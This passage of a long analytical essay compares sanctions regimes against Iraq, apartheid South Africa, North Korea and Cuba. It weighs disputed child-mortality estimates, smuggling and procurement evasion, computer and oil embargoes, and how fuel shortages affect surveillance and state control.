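For years the best-known claim about the embargo was that it had killed half a million children. In *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, Dyson and Cetorelli (2017) trace the origin of that number and explain why they think it was false. In 1995 a small survey in Baghdad that used interviewers supplied by the Iraqi government led to an estimate of 567,000 child deaths. When outside interviewers joined return visits over the next two years, many of the reported deaths could not be confirmed, and some had been miscarriages or stillbirths.

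A much larger survey by UNICEF, the UN children's agency, seemed to settle the question in 1999. UNICEF and the government surveyed about 24,000 households in the centre and south of the country. The results showed that deaths before the age of five rose from 56 per 1,000 births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. An independent panel found nothing wrong with the survey.

Three large household surveys after Saddam's fall asked mothers for their full birth histories, which researchers can use to reconstruct child death rates in earlier years. All three put the rate for 1995–2000 at around 40 per 1,000, with only a slight rise in 1991. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that Saddam's government rigged the 1999 data. Nobody has shown who altered the answers or at what stage, and surveys of this kind do miss child deaths, especially when the mothers are older. The organisers of the 2004 survey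 found their first results so low that they interviewed every household again. But if the 1999 figure of 131 were correct, mothers in all three surveys would have had to leave out about two deaths in three, which is hard to believe.

The embargo may still have killed many children. Iraq made much slower progress against child mortality than its neighbours, and a working group for Volcker's inquiry estimated up to 68,000 excess deaths among under-fives between 1991 and 1996. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* reports both this estimate and a competing one of 380,000 to 480,000 for 1991–98, which relied on the 1999 survey. Even the lower figure includes the effects of war and bombing.

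According to Dyson and Cetorelli, the fraud was meant to turn foreign opinion against the embargo. Punishment is supposed to work because a ruler loses when his people suffer, but Saddam's government exaggerated Iraqis' suffering because it saw an advantage in it.

The Iraqi dispute still affects arguments about sanctions everywhere. Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot (2025), in *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality*, published in *The Lancet Global Health*, estimated the worldwide toll from data on 152 countries between 1971 and 2021. For each age group, their basic equation was

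$$\ln m_{it} = \beta S_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \alpha_i + \tau_t + \varepsilon_{it},$$

where *m* is the death rate in country *i* and year *t*, *S* marks whether the country was under sanctions, and *X* covers factors such as income, schooling, democracy and war. The terms α and τ absorb whatever is constant about a country or common to a year, and ε is the remaining error. They also reweighted the comparison countries to resemble the sanctioned ones. For children under five they found a β of 0.084, which means a death rate about 9 percent higher under sanctions.

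By such estimates, sanctions imposed by the United States or the European Union without the UN caused 564,258 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021, with an uncertainty range of about 368,000 to 761,000. That is roughly five times the number of battle deaths. Mortality rose only after sanctions began and kept rising the longer they lasted, which supports the view that sanctions caused the increase.

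To separate the two further, Rodríguez and colleagues used votes in the UN General Assembly. The United States and the European Union are more likely to sanction governments that vote differently from them, and voting should not affect health directly. The weakness of this method is that governments hostile to the West may also manage their economies badly. Most of the results held after controlling for trade and economic policy, but these controls cannot capture everything a bad government does. Iran is also an awkward case, since Majdzadeh (2026) notes no clear break in its life expectancy.

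The worldwide figure is also weak evidence about Iraq, because the UN imposed that embargo. Rodríguez and colleagues detected no effect of UN sanctions on mortality, though their data could not rule out a large one. An earlier study that Majdzadeh cites linked UN sanctions to a loss of 1.2 to 1.4 years of life expectancy.

### Rations, officers and insiders

In the spring of 1991, seven months into the embargo, Shiites revolted in the south and Kurds in the north, though defeat in Kuwait was probably a bigger cause than the loss of trade. The army crushed the southern revolt. The Kurds had foreign protection, and Saddam eventually withdrew from three northern governorates that held 15 to 20 percent of the population. There was no other revolt on that scale in the centre and south while he ruled.

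Control of food was part of the reason the embargo left Saddam Hussein in place. Iraq had imported about 70 percent of its food, and the government began rationing almost as soon as the embargo started. Rationing required a register of households, and the embargo gave people a reason to stay on it. A family that went into hiding or sheltered a deserter risked losing its flour and cooking oil as well as being arrested. The government could deter others by cutting off only a few families.

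Oil-for-Food kept the rationing system supplied. UN staff ran the programme in the Kurdish north, but in the other fifteen governorates the Iraqi government distributed the goods and UN observers only watched. Dyson and Cetorelli think rationing probably helped to keep child deaths down, but the same deliveries also made families more dependent on the state. In Sharp's fable, the old man starves once the monkeys stop gathering fruit for him, whereas the Iraqi government controlled the distribution of food that came from abroad.

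Hardship also weakened the people who might have organised resistance. The Iraq Survey Group (2004), which searched for Iraq's weapons after the invasion under Charles Duelfer, found that war and sanctions had reduced civil society to a rudimentary level. Sharp had thought embargoes useful in support of a strong internal resistance, but this one helped weaken the little resistance Iraq had.

Saddam protected himself from his soldiers by paying some of them better than others and having them watch one another. The Republican Guard had better pay and equipment than the regular army, and a smaller Special Republican Guard protected him from everyone else, including the Republican Guard. Lopez and Cortright report that money from smuggling and kickbacks went mostly to the army and the internal security services, with some left for palaces and bribes to loyalists.

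Officers still plotted against him. He put down a conspiracy in the Republican Guard in 1992. In 1995, after the government had executed a general from the Dulaim tribe, he crushed a revolt by members of the tribe around Ramadi. In 1996 his intelligence services broke up a plot that the CIA had backed through exiled officers. All three came in the first six years of the embargo, which fits Langer's estimate that the added danger of a coup fades over about that period, though a lost war would also have made officers restless early on.

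The most senior defector was Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, who had overseen weapons procurement. He fled to Jordan in 1995 and confirmed to UN inspectors that Iraq had produced anthrax and other biological weapons on a large scale. His defection damaged the weapons programme but did very little harm to Saddam. Kamel returned early in 1996, trusting a promise of pardon, and was killed within days. Saddam's younger son Qusay later had the final say on procurement, so control stayed in the family.

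### Oil across the land borders

The Independent Inquiry Committee estimated that Iraq sold $10.99 billion of oil outside the Oil-for-Food programme. Iraq collected another $1.81 billion in surcharges and kickbacks within the programme.

| Source of illicit income | 1991–96 | 1997–2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Oil to Jordan | $2.60 billion | $3.38 billion |
| Oil to Syria | none | $3.13 billion |
| Oil to Turkey | none | $0.81 billion |
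| Oil to Egypt and private buyers | none | $1.08 billion |
| Surcharges on programme oil | none | $0.23 billion |
| Kickbacks on programme imports | none | $1.58 billion |
| Total | $2.60 billion | $10.20 billion |

Both kinds of fraud inside the programme relied on false prices. A supplier with goods worth $100 would invoice for $110, collect the full amount from the UN account and send $10 to Baghdad. Iraq sold oil below the market price, and the buyer paid back a surcharge of 10 to 50 cents a barrel out of the profit. Britain and the United States largely stopped the surcharges from October 2001 by withholding approval of the price until tankers had loaded, when the oil's market value was known. Iraq dropped the surcharge a year later. No government made a comparable effort against kickbacks on imports.

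Less money leaked from the UN account than its reputation suggests. Iraq recovered $1.81 billion through surcharges and kickbacks, under 3 percent of the programme's oil revenue. About 90 percent by value of the oil sold outside the programme went to Jordan, Syria and Turkey, where the fleet in the Gulf could not stop it.

Several governments knew about this trade and allowed it to continue. The United States tolerated Iraq's sales to Jordan and Turkey, allies that the embargo had hurt, while Russia and France were reluctant to act against the trade with Syria. The Security Council committee in charge of the embargo worked by consensus, so any member could block action. When Iraq and Syria reopened an old pipeline in November 2000, the committee could not agree to send Syria a letter asking about it. Syria joined the Security Council in 2002 and could block inquiries itself.

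Less than half of the oil money, about $4.5 billion, reached Iraq as cash. In the early years Jordan paid largely in goods and by cancelling old debts. Cash receipts between 1991 and 1996 averaged about $218 million a year, which was very little for a state that had recently spent over $15 billion a year on its armed forces, but enough to pay for a large police force. At $50 a month each, a generous wage when inflation had cut many official salaries to a few dollars, it would have paid more than 360,000 informers or guards for a year. In practice the government could pay most of them in dinars, which it printed, and keep the dollars for imports and favours.

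### What the embargo did to the army

The Iraq Survey Group notes that the ban on military goods covered component parts and software as well as finished weapons. An army can run for a long time without new tanks, but not without replacement tracks, engines and gun barrels. When parts stop arriving, mechanics strip some vehicles to keep others moving, and the number that work falls every year.

Iraqi military spending fell to less than $1.4 billion a year through the 1990s, according to State Department estimates cited by Lopez and Cortright. By 1998 Iraq had imported $47 billion less in arms than it would have at the pace of the 1980s. That comparison overstates the loss, because Iraq was at war with Iran for most of the 1980s and would probably have bought less in peacetime. Still, the shortfall was many times what smuggling could replace. In 1998 the Center for Strategic and International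 Studies described the army's main weapons as "decaying, obsolete, or obsolescent".

Iraq's air force did not fly against the invasion of 2003, and American soldiers later dug some of its aircraft out of the sand. This is limited evidence that the embargo had weakened the air force, because Saddam may have chosen to hide even working aircraft from a far stronger enemy, and coalition patrols had kept Iraqi aircraft out of much of the country's airspace for years.

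Some parts got through the embargo. Al-Basha'ir, a front company that bought for the military, used a second, harmless-looking set of documents that described spare tank parts as air-conditioning systems. The New York Sun's *China, France Aided Saddam with Weapons*, an account of the Iraq Survey Group's findings, reports that radar jammers and night-vision goggles arrived on weekly flights from Damascus. It also reports that efforts to supply parts for Iraq's French-designed Roland anti-aircraft missiles continued until 23 days before the invasion.

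Denial worked best against the weapons programmes. UN inspectors accounted for all but two of Iraq's 819 banned Scud missiles and disposed of 480,000 litres of chemical agent. They dismantled the nuclear programme and demolished the main biological weapons plant in 1996. Controls abroad made the programmes harder to restart. In August 1995, after a tip from Israeli intelligence, the CIA intercepted 115 missile gyroscopes on their way through Jordan. A month later, inspectors pulled another consignment out of the Tigris, where Iraqi officials had dumped it.

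It is harder to say how much of this the embargo achieved. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq's weapons capability was "essentially destroyed in 1991", as quoted in the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.N. officials say report ignored plans to monitor Iraqi weapons*. If so, bombing, inspectors and Iraq's own disposal of its stocks destroyed most of that capability in the first year, and the embargo mainly stopped Saddam from rebuilding it. The embargo also helped the inspectors to stay. Rolf Ekeus, who led them until 1997, thought the prospect of an end to sanctions had sustained his work for almost all of that time, and Iraq accepted permanent monitoring in 1993 in the hope of relief.

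In 1999, Lopez and Cortright called for economic sanctions to be suspended, arguing in *End UN Sanctions against Iraq* that the harm to Iraqis and to the UN far outweighed any further gains. Their later praise for the embargo is largely consistent with this, because they gave most credit to its controls on weapons and money. Oil-for-Food is some evidence that these controls could work without impoverishing everyone. After 1996, Iraq imported much more food and medicine while its army continued to decay.

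The controls might not have lasted. Saddam predicted in January 2000 that the embargo would "corrode by itself", in a speech quoted in the Iraq Survey Group's chapter *Regime Finance and Procurement*. The former CIA analyst Kenneth Pollack also expected it to erode, and used this to argue for war. Lopez and Cortright replied that the Security Council had agreed in May 2002 on a narrower embargo, aimed at weapons and related imports, which could have continued. Iraq's oil sales outside the programme give Pollack's view some support, as they rose from $349 million in 1998 to $2.48 billion in 2002. The invasion came less than a year after the narrower embargo was agreed, too soon to show whether it would last. Duelfer wrote in 2004 that, without the attacks of 11 September 2001, Saddam might well still have been in power.

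### Policing without tank parts

Saddam's police needed rifles, cars, petrol, files and informers. Iraq made its own Kalashnikov-type rifles, which last for decades with little care. Cars and their parts have civilian uses and came in with other goods. The embargo stopped Iraq from selling its oil abroad, but its refineries still supplied the home market, and the country consumed more than 100 million barrels every year from 1992 to 2002. The embargo was therefore unlikely to leave the police short of petrol.

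The police also faced much weaker opponents than the army did. A tank with a worn gun and no night sights is nearly useless against an American armoured division, but it still frightens people who have only rifles or no guns at all. In August 1996, six years into the embargo, Iraqi tanks helped one Kurdish party take the city of Erbil from another.

Poverty also made it cheaper for Saddam to hire people to enforce his rule. When a teacher's salary buys only a few trays of eggs, a security job with extra rations attracts plenty of applicants, and an informer will work for less. Kaempfer, Lowenberg and Mertens predicted that sanctions would increase the reward for loyalty by making a ruler's favours scarcer. The embargo on Iraq did this while also depriving the army of equipment.

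An embargo might do more damage to a secret police that relied on imported cameras and drones. But the effort to deny Iraq weapons had advantages that an embargo on police equipment would probably lack. More than 100 inspectors, whom Iraq had accepted only after losing a war, worked inside the country with their own sensors and cameras. Most of what they were looking for had few innocent uses.

Oil-for-Food illustrates how hard it would be to screen civilian goods for police use. The number of items in its import contracts grew from about 8,500 to nearly 185,000, and the Independent Inquiry Committee found that the UN's team of customs experts had not grown to match. The experts could not even tell whether prices were fair, so they would have had little chance of working out whether a computer ordered for the electricity ministry would end up with the secret police.

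## South Africa: embargoes on computers and oil under apartheid

In February 1978 the United States banned all exports to South Africa's police and armed forces, including office computers, but let most other South African customers keep buying. US licensing officials then had to judge whether a machine ordered by a civilian office would end up with the police. UN customs experts faced much the same problem in Iraq twenty years later. The ban was an early attempt to deny a state the equipment it used to control its population. It was part of a wider campaign against apartheid, under which governments elected by the white minority classified everyone by race and decided where the black majority could live and work. Many oil-exporting countries were trying to cut off South Africa's fuel at the same time.

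### Passbooks and registers

The pass laws required black adults to carry a document showing that they had permission to live or work in areas reserved for whites. The police could demand it at any time, and a missing stamp could lead to a fine, jail or removal to a rural reserve. In the 1950s Hendrik Verwoerd, the minister in charge and later prime minister, replaced various older papers with a single passbook tied to a central register in Pretoria. Under his plan, as *History and the Technopolitics of Identity* (Edwards and Hecht, 2010) describes it, clerks would take each holder's fingerprints and file them twice, once by identity number and once by the pattern of the prints. The police could then identify anyone they stopped, and officials could send black workers wherever employers needed them.

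The register never worked like this. Specialists had to compare each new set of prints with those already on file to make sure nobody registered twice, and in the 1950s they could classify only about 300,000 sets a year. By 1966 the bureau held almost ten million sets, which would take 33 years to classify at that rate. People also learned to forge the passbooks. The bureau was so little help in tracing wanted men that the police told officers to stop sending it enquiries. The passbook remained useful mainly as a pretext for stopping and arresting people in the street, which took large numbers of policemen.

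Officials hoped that computers would fix the register. ICL, a British manufacturer, supplied the machines for the black population's records, and copying these onto magnetic tape began in 1966 and took more than five years. IBM had lost that contract to ICL, but it built a second register for white, Asian and "Coloured" (the official term for mixed-ancestry) people. Conrad (1982), in *U.S. Data Processing Corporations Are Supplying South Africa with the Brains*, reports that this register ran on two IBM 370 mainframes and held details of seven million people. IBM defended its contract by saying that the register did not cover black South Africans. Conrad replied that the register still supported the racial classification on which apartheid rested.

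The police had an ICL mainframe from 1973 and had connected it to 55 terminals around the country by 1978. They used it most successfully to recover stolen vehicles. The Anti-Apartheid Movement's *Computerising Apartheid* (1978), a British campaign pamphlet, argued that terminals at border posts would also help the security police catch opponents trying to leave. This claim is plausible, but the pamphlet inferred it from the location of the terminals and had no direct evidence.

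Conrad's article drew on a longer study, the American Friends Service Committee's *Automating apartheid* (1982). *Automating apartheid* describes an imagined police raid in which an operator asks a computer for the names, pass numbers and fingerprints of every black resident of a street and gets them at once. Edwards and Hecht doubt that this could have happened. The fingerprints stayed on paper, in rooms full of filing drawers, until the end of apartheid. In 2004 Edwards interviewed about two dozen current and former officials and computer staff, whose accounts suggest that the machines mostly helped clerks enter and correct records. To find activists, the police relied on a network of informers, many recruited through detention and torture. The evidence on what the computers did is uncertain, because some interviewees had reason to play down their role and the police destroyed most of their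 own files around 1992.

If Edwards and Hecht are right, even a complete computer embargo would have done little immediately to hinder the police in enforcing the pass laws. It would have slowed record-keeping, but the police already enforced the laws without much help from the records.

### The computer embargo

South Africa looked like an easy target for a computer embargo. It had almost no computer industry of its own and never more than 2,000 mainframes, which were large, delicate and hard to hide. A few American and European firms supplied nearly all of them, so those firms' governments could cut off the supply if they agreed to act together. In 1971 the head of the US manufacturer Burroughs in South Africa said that the economy would "grind to a halt" without Western computer technology, a remark quoted in a brief on computers and apartheid by the American activist Richard Leonard.

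The United States and Britain disagreed over whether the UN arms embargo on South Africa covered computers. The Security Council had called for a voluntary embargo in 1963 and made it mandatory in November 1977. The new resolution covered weapons, paramilitary police equipment and spare parts, but did not mention computers. President Jimmy Carter's administration decided that computers counted as arms-related material. Britain, whose government owned about a quarter of the computer maker ICL, treated them as normal trade even when the buyer was the police. ICL could therefore bid for orders that IBM had to refuse, and in 1978 it was replacing the South African police's mainframe with two newer models. About 2,000 of its British employees went on strike that year over its sales to the South African police.

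The American rule went beyond the UN resolution. According to *United States Restrictions on Exports to South Africa* (1979), it prohibited any export that the seller knew, or had reason to know, was for the police or military, which gave sellers some reason not to ask many questions. In March 1982 the Reagan administration loosened the controls. American components could now generally make up as much as 20 percent of the value of foreign-made systems sold to the security forces, and most government agencies could expect approval for computers unless they would use them to enforce apartheid. An official at the export licensing office admitted to Conrad that it had no criteria for judging how useful an item would be to the police. In 1983 the administration named five "apartheid-enforcing" agencies that could not receive computers, which left the others free to order them.

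Congress tightened the rules again in October 1986, after Reagan had rejected the bill in the White House's *Veto of H.R. 4868* (1986). The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 99-440* (1986), better known as the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act, banned exports of computers, software and servicing equipment to eight kinds of public body, including the police, the prisons, the military and the authorities that controlled the movement of black people. The ban also covered any local or "homeland" government that did any of the same work. Other government offices could buy computers only if a system of checks ensured that the barred bodies would not use them. In principle, this addressed the risk that civilian offices would pass on machines or data, but it came more than eight years after the first American ban, and by then most of the government already had computers.

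### How the machines still arrived

Most of the leakage was legal. By 1980 American firms made about 75 percent of computer sales in South Africa and 77 percent of rentals. An industry analyst cited by Conrad estimated that more than 70 percent of the equipment these firms sold was made in their factories in other countries. By that estimate, machines built in the United States made up less than about 23 percent of computer sales (0.75 × 0.30). The 1978 rule covered American goods re-exported from elsewhere, but it let firms keep supplying barred customers with parts made abroad. In 1979 the US embassy reported to Washington that most American firms seemed to have kept up their sales by switching to non-US components.

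American parts also reached the police inside other firms' products. In 1978, nine disc storage units made by the American company Control Data arrived at police headquarters in a system that ICL had assembled in Britain. Control Data denied responsibility, and the US Commerce Department investigated. Local companies took over much of the maintenance of military machines, so the manufacturers no longer had to send their own engineers.

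South Africa's State Tender Board bought equipment for several departments at once, including the military, and could hide which department would use it. ARMSCOR, the state arms company, was on the prohibited list, but its subsidiaries were not. One subsidiary, the aircraft maker Atlas, received an American Univac computer in 1981 with Washington's approval. A trade magazine quoted in the Anti-Apartheid Movement pamphlet reported that a state agency called Infoplan was paying private companies to buy larger computers than they needed, so that the government could use the spare capacity in an emergency.

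In the early 2000s, black South Africans sued IBM under an American law that lets foreigners sue in American courts over violations of international law. Part of the case concerned Bophuthatswana, one of the ten homelands, territories to which the South African government assigned black citizens so that it could take away their South African citizenship. The plaintiffs alleged that IBM had designed the hardware and software for Bophuthatswana's identity document in the United States and then handed the system over to the homeland's government. They also alleged that IBM's South African subsidiary had trained officials to use such systems.

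An appeals court ruled against the plaintiffs in 2015. In *Balintulo v. Ford Motor Co*, Cabranes (2015) accepted that an American court could in principle consider IBM's design of the system in the United States. But he found that the complaint showed at most that IBM knew its work might help apartheid, while the law required that it had acted for that purpose. EFF, a digital-rights group that had supported the plaintiffs, called the standard unrealistically high. The International Human Rights Clinic's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, which asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, claimed that IBM and Ford had got round sanctions by creating new companies. The case ended before either side had to prove its facts, so this and the other allegations remain unproven.

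In October 1986 IBM announced that it would sell its South African business to local employees, and most other American computer companies soon left too. IBM's former managing director there told Edwards that top management no longer wanted to spend so much time defending the company's presence to Congress and the public. Shareholder protests and bad publicity therefore had more effect on IBM than the export rules did. But a locally owned dealer could still sell to many customers, and South Africa kept its registers running after the companies left.

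### Oil, coal and middlemen

South Africa had plenty of coal and very little oil. Arab exporters stopped selling to it in 1973, but Iran, which supplied most of its crude, continued until the revolution of 1979. After that, nearly every major oil exporter officially refused to sell to South Africa. Amsterdam University Press's *Embargo* (1994), a history by people who campaigned for the oil sanctions and monitored them, covers the sanctions from the first calls for them in 1960 to their end in 1993. The Security Council never made the sanctions mandatory, and no navy stopped tankers bound for South Africa.

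The government prepared in several ways. It stored crude in disused coal mines, keeping the amount secret, and gave coal and electricity as much of the country's energy load as it could. Its most ambitious answer was to make liquid fuel from coal. Sasol, a state-backed company, had opened a first plant in 1955 and added two much larger ones in the early 1980s. The plants heat coal with steam and oxygen to produce carbon monoxide and hydrogen, then pass the gases over an iron catalyst, which joins them into chains like those in petrol and diesel:

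$$n\,\mathrm{CO} + (2n+1)\,\mathrm{H_2} \rightarrow \mathrm{C}_n\mathrm{H}_{2n+2} + n\,\mathrm{H_2O}.$$

The process loses more than half of the coal's energy and needs enormous plants, so few countries with access to cheap crude have used it. At their height, Sasol's plants met perhaps a third of South Africa's demand for liquid fuel. The country still needed foreign help to build them, and an American contractor, Fluor, managed the construction of the two larger plants. The plants also gave the armed wing of the African National Congress (ANC), the main black opposition movement, a few large targets. It bombed Sasol sites in June 1980 but did not stop production for long.

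Middlemen supplied the rest of the oil. The Shipping Research Bureau, a Dutch group that tracked tankers, counted 150 going to South Africa between January 1979 and March 1980, or ten a month, according to the Multinational Monitor's *Reports* (1981). Some may have carried other cargo. At the end of 1979 the tanker Salem, using a false name, unloaded most of a cargo of Kuwaiti crude at Durban. Its crew then scuttled it off West Africa to hide the theft of the oil. Another broker, Marino Chiavelli, earned $7.5 million a month from a secret agreement made in 1980, according to Koch's *How Chiavelli earned his tax free millions* (1995).

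Such traders charged a premium for the political and commercial risk. The state reimbursed the importers from a fund financed by a fuel levy on motorists. Sharife's *Liberia, flags of convenience and corporate capitalism* quotes President P.W. Botha's 1986 estimate that oil cost South Africa an extra 22 billion rand between 1973 and 1984. That averages about 1.8 billion rand a year, when a rand was usually worth more than a dollar. The estimate is very rough because Botha compared the cost with what South Africa would "normally" have spent, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the embargo and how much from rising world prices.

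The oil embargo failed to deny South Africa oil. Police vehicles and army lorries had fuel throughout, because the government could give them priority and pay whatever a trader asked. But the embargo made the state poorer and diverted a great deal of capital into coal plants that made sense mainly because of it.

### Why the pass laws went in 1986

The government repealed the pass laws in the middle of 1986, while its computers were improving. The Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act became law and IBM's departure became public that October, so neither can explain the repeal. Only the weaker computer rules were in force at the time of the repeal, and they hadn't stopped the state from expanding its records. That same year, the state merged the separate racial registers into one database and began replacing both the passbook and the document issued to other groups with a single bar-coded identity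 book.

A more convincing explanation is that the pass laws had become unenforceable. Police had arrested millions of people under them over the decades, but people kept returning to the cities because employers there hired them, and even illegal work paid more than they could earn in a homeland. Factories increasingly wanted settled, trained workers, whereas the pass laws were designed to supply cheap labour that the government could send away. Black trade unions, legal from 1979, also gave workers a way to make the system harder to maintain.

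From September 1984, residents of the townships, the segregated black settlements outside the cities, revolted. They boycotted rents and schools, attacked councillors and police, and made some areas impossible to govern. The government changed its method of control more than it lost control. Botha repealed the hated pass laws, one of the easier concessions he could make, while police detained thousands of people under a national state of emergency.

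The revolt also set off a financial crisis. In July 1985 Chase Manhattan, an American bank, refused to renew its short-term loans to South African borrowers, and other banks followed. The rand fell steeply, and in September the government froze repayments on about $14 billion of foreign debt. The banks were mainly protecting their money, though pressure from shareholders and customers at home made leaving easier. No government had ordered them to leave, so this was not strictly a sanction, but it did more harm than any official measure until then. The 1986 Act then prohibited new American loans to the South African government and new investment in the country.

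### What ended white rule

F.W. de Klerk, who succeeded Botha in 1989, legalised the ANC and released Nelson Mandela in February 1990. Negotiations led to an election in April 1994 in which every adult could vote. Those who credit sanctions can point to the Act, in which Congress had said it would end the measures if South Africa freed Mandela and other political prisoners, lifted the emergency, legalised political parties, repealed two central apartheid laws and began talks. One of these laws was the Population Registration Act, the legal basis of the racial register. By mid-1991 de Klerk had done most of this, and President George H.W. Bush lifted the sanctions because, he said, they had achieved their purpose (American Institute in Taiwan, *Sanctions Against South Africa*). Mandela had asked Congress in 1990 to keep them in place until the change was irreversible.

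The match between the demands and the concessions suggests that sanctions had an effect, but the ANC had been making nearly the same demands, and de Klerk needed its agreement. A better argument for sanctions starts with the debt crisis. Unable to borrow abroad, South Africa had to export more than it imported to repay its creditors, which held down growth for the rest of the decade. White South Africans bore some of the economic harm, and unlike most people under autocratic rule, they could vote. In March 1992 about 69 percent of white voters supported continuing the negotiations, after de Klerk's side had warned that a "no" vote would bring back isolation. People harmed by sanctions could therefore put pressure on the government through elections, which they could not do in Iraq.

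The economist Philip Levy made a good case in 1999 that trade sanctions had only a modest economic effect. He gave more weight to black opposition, the growing cost of apartheid itself and the collapse of communism in ending apartheid. The timing supports him on the last point. The National Party had long presented the ANC as an arm of Moscow. By the time de Klerk acted, the Berlin Wall had fallen and the Soviet Union could not support a revolution in southern Africa, so negotiating looked much less dangerous. Western governments had also lost a reason to tolerate the apartheid government as an ally against communism.

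Edwards and Hecht think that the activists who campaigned over computers and nuclear technology contributed substantially to the end of apartheid, even though they exaggerated what the computers could do. They mainly credit publicity, investigation and pressure on companies, and offer no evidence that the police lacked computers. The financial pressure probably mattered a good deal, and the trade measures somewhat less. The computer and oil embargoes added cost and stigma, but it is hard to find a decision the government made because it had run out of computers or oil. The revolt seems the most important cause, because it frightened the banks, kept apartheid in the news abroad and convinced many whites that they could not keep governing by force.

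### A state that needed the people it controlled

White South Africans made up only about one in six of the population, and the mines, farms and factories depended on black workers. The government therefore had to stop black people from living in white areas while letting them in each day to work, and it used the computerised register for both purposes. In 1978, ICL's managing director in South Africa told a business magazine that one of the company's machines stored information about black people's skills, so that when an employer needed a skilled worker, "he can be easily traced".

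The need for black workers gave black South Africans leverage over the state that neither embargo could have given them. Workers stopped production by staying at home, and in 1987 more than a quarter of a million miners went on strike for three weeks. The government could arrest strikers and dismiss many of them, but it could not send the whole workforce to the homelands without closing the mines whose revenue paid for the police. Businessmen who needed workers to turn up began talking to the ANC in exile in 1985, years before the government admitted to doing so.

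An automated economy would have weakened workers' hold over the government. If machines had dug the gold and coal, employers would have had no reason to hire people without passes, and a strike would have done the government little harm. Modern fingerprint and face matching would also have solved part of the problem that defeated Verwoerd's clerks. But the government would have had to import much more equipment, and then spare parts for both the mines and the cameras. Its foreign suppliers would have gained some of the power the miners had in 1987 to stop the economy, although the record of ICL and IBM gives little reason to think they would have been eager to use it.

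## North Korea and Cuba: cutting off fuel and electricity

North Korea and Cuba have had far less oil to distribute than South Africa, whose police never lacked petrol. The UN Security Council has capped North Korea's oil imports since 2017, and the country had already adapted to using very little. Cuba lost most of its imported oil within weeks at the start of 2026.

### A long squeeze on North Korea

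The Security Council passed Resolution 2397 in December 2017, after North Korea tested an intercontinental missile. The resolution limits the country's imports to 4 million barrels of crude oil and 500,000 barrels of refined products a year. Together the caps allow about 12,300 barrels a day for some 26 million people. The cap on refined products, which include petrol and diesel, is roughly three litres per person per year. The resolution also bans the sale of machinery and electrical equipment, a customs category that includes video cameras.

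North Korea has evaded the caps mostly by having its tankers take on oil from foreign ships at sea. A UN panel of experts tracked the deliveries and repeatedly judged that they had exceeded the cap on refined petroleum, although its totals depended on assumptions about how full each tanker was. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. North Korean tankers began loading at a Russian port that month, and a monitoring team set up by eleven governments later estimated that they had collected more than a million barrels by October, at least twice the yearly limit. North Korea was sending Russia shells and missiles for the war in Ukraine, and later sent soldiers.

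North Korea also steals cryptocurrency, using a few thousand hackers to bring in income without taxing anyone. The UN panel investigated thefts worth about $3 billion between 2017 and 2023, and the FBI blamed North Korea for taking some $1.5 billion from a single exchange, Bybit, in February 2025. At $100 a barrel, a year's legal allowance of oil would cost $450 million, less than a third of the amount stolen from Bybit. The thieves lose part of the money in laundering it, and smugglers charge more than the market price, but lack of cash is probably no longer the main reason ordinary North Koreans have so little fuel. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: North Korea* (2026) describes worsening hunger in a year when the government gave priority to weapons.

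### Cameras without current

The shortage does hold back digital surveillance. For *Digital Surveillance in North Korea*, a report for the research programme 38 North, Williams and Slavney (2024) drew on state media, interviews with 40 escapees and a survey of 100 people still living in the country. They found cameras in most city classrooms shown on state media, in some workplaces and above main roads, and facial recognition at Pyongyang's airport. Citizens must give fingerprints and a photograph to renew their identity cards. But Williams and Slavney found no national system like China's that links all this together.

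The two researchers give the shortage of electricity as a main reason why North Korea's camera surveillance is limited. Escapees from the countryside described months without power, and those from Pyongyang described having it for several hours a day. Solar panels are common and could run a camera, but the researchers found no solar-powered cameras, so they suspect other shortages as well. The 3G phone network probably cannot carry video from thousands of cameras. Many systems run on a computer near the camera, which suggests a lack of large data centres. Most of the hardware comes from China and has to be bought with foreign currency.

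The fuel caps can explain only a little of this. North Korea makes most of its electricity from coal and hydropower, and its grid was failing long before 2017. The ban on electrical equipment has not kept cameras out. Isihimaru and Kang (2025), reporting for the news agency Asiapress, found that cities in the north had replaced existing cameras with better ones and added many more. The new cameras were reportedly made in China and apparently had facial recognition. North Korea also began installing a 4G network in late 2023, which should ease the data bottleneck.

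For now the state relies on people to watch its citizens. Some estimates put one North Korean in twenty in the surveillance system, which would be about 1.3 million officials, neighbourhood leaders and informers. Informers can work in a blackout, for example by noticing that a neighbour has more visitors than usual. But informers and policemen take bribes, which gives North Koreans a little freedom to trade or watch foreign films. Williams and Slavney report that the government has begun to point cameras at its own security services, apparently to stop the bribery. Poor electricity has therefore kept the ruler dependent on people for longer than he might like, but it has not put him in danger, because those people still obey.

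### How the United States cut off Cuba's oil

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and flew him to New York to face drug charges. Years of sanctions had failed to remove him. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over, and most of the system he had run stayed in place. The ministers in charge of the army and police at first kept their posts. The US government chose to work with Rodríguez's government, largely over oil, instead of replacing it.

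Cuba had depended on Venezuelan oil, but those shipments now stopped. The same month, President Donald Trump threatened tariffs on any country that sold oil to Cuba, and Mexico suspended its shipments. Venezuela and Mexico had supplied three quarters of Cuba's imported crude, according to *El grifo de Rubio*, an Al Momento column that draws on a Wall Street Journal analysis. Apart from American cargoes, the only tanker to arrive after January was a Russian one in March. The US Coast Guard intercepted ships in June and September.

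Strictly speaking, only the interceptions were a blockade, though many reports use the word for all of these measures. The interceptions began after most of the oil had stopped. The tariff threat did more to cut the supply, because it gave suppliers a reason not to deliver. Such a threat is cheaper than a naval cordon, but only a very large importer such as the United States can use it.

UA.News' *US sold $230 million worth of fuel to Cuban companies* (2026) puts Cuba's own oil output at about 27,000 barrels a day and its need at about 100,000. Per person, that output is nearly six times what the UN caps let North Korea import. Cuba still suffered more from the sudden cut than North Korea did, because it had built its economy around oil, which produces over 80 percent of its electricity. North Korea has been short of oil for thirty years and has few oil-fired power stations left.

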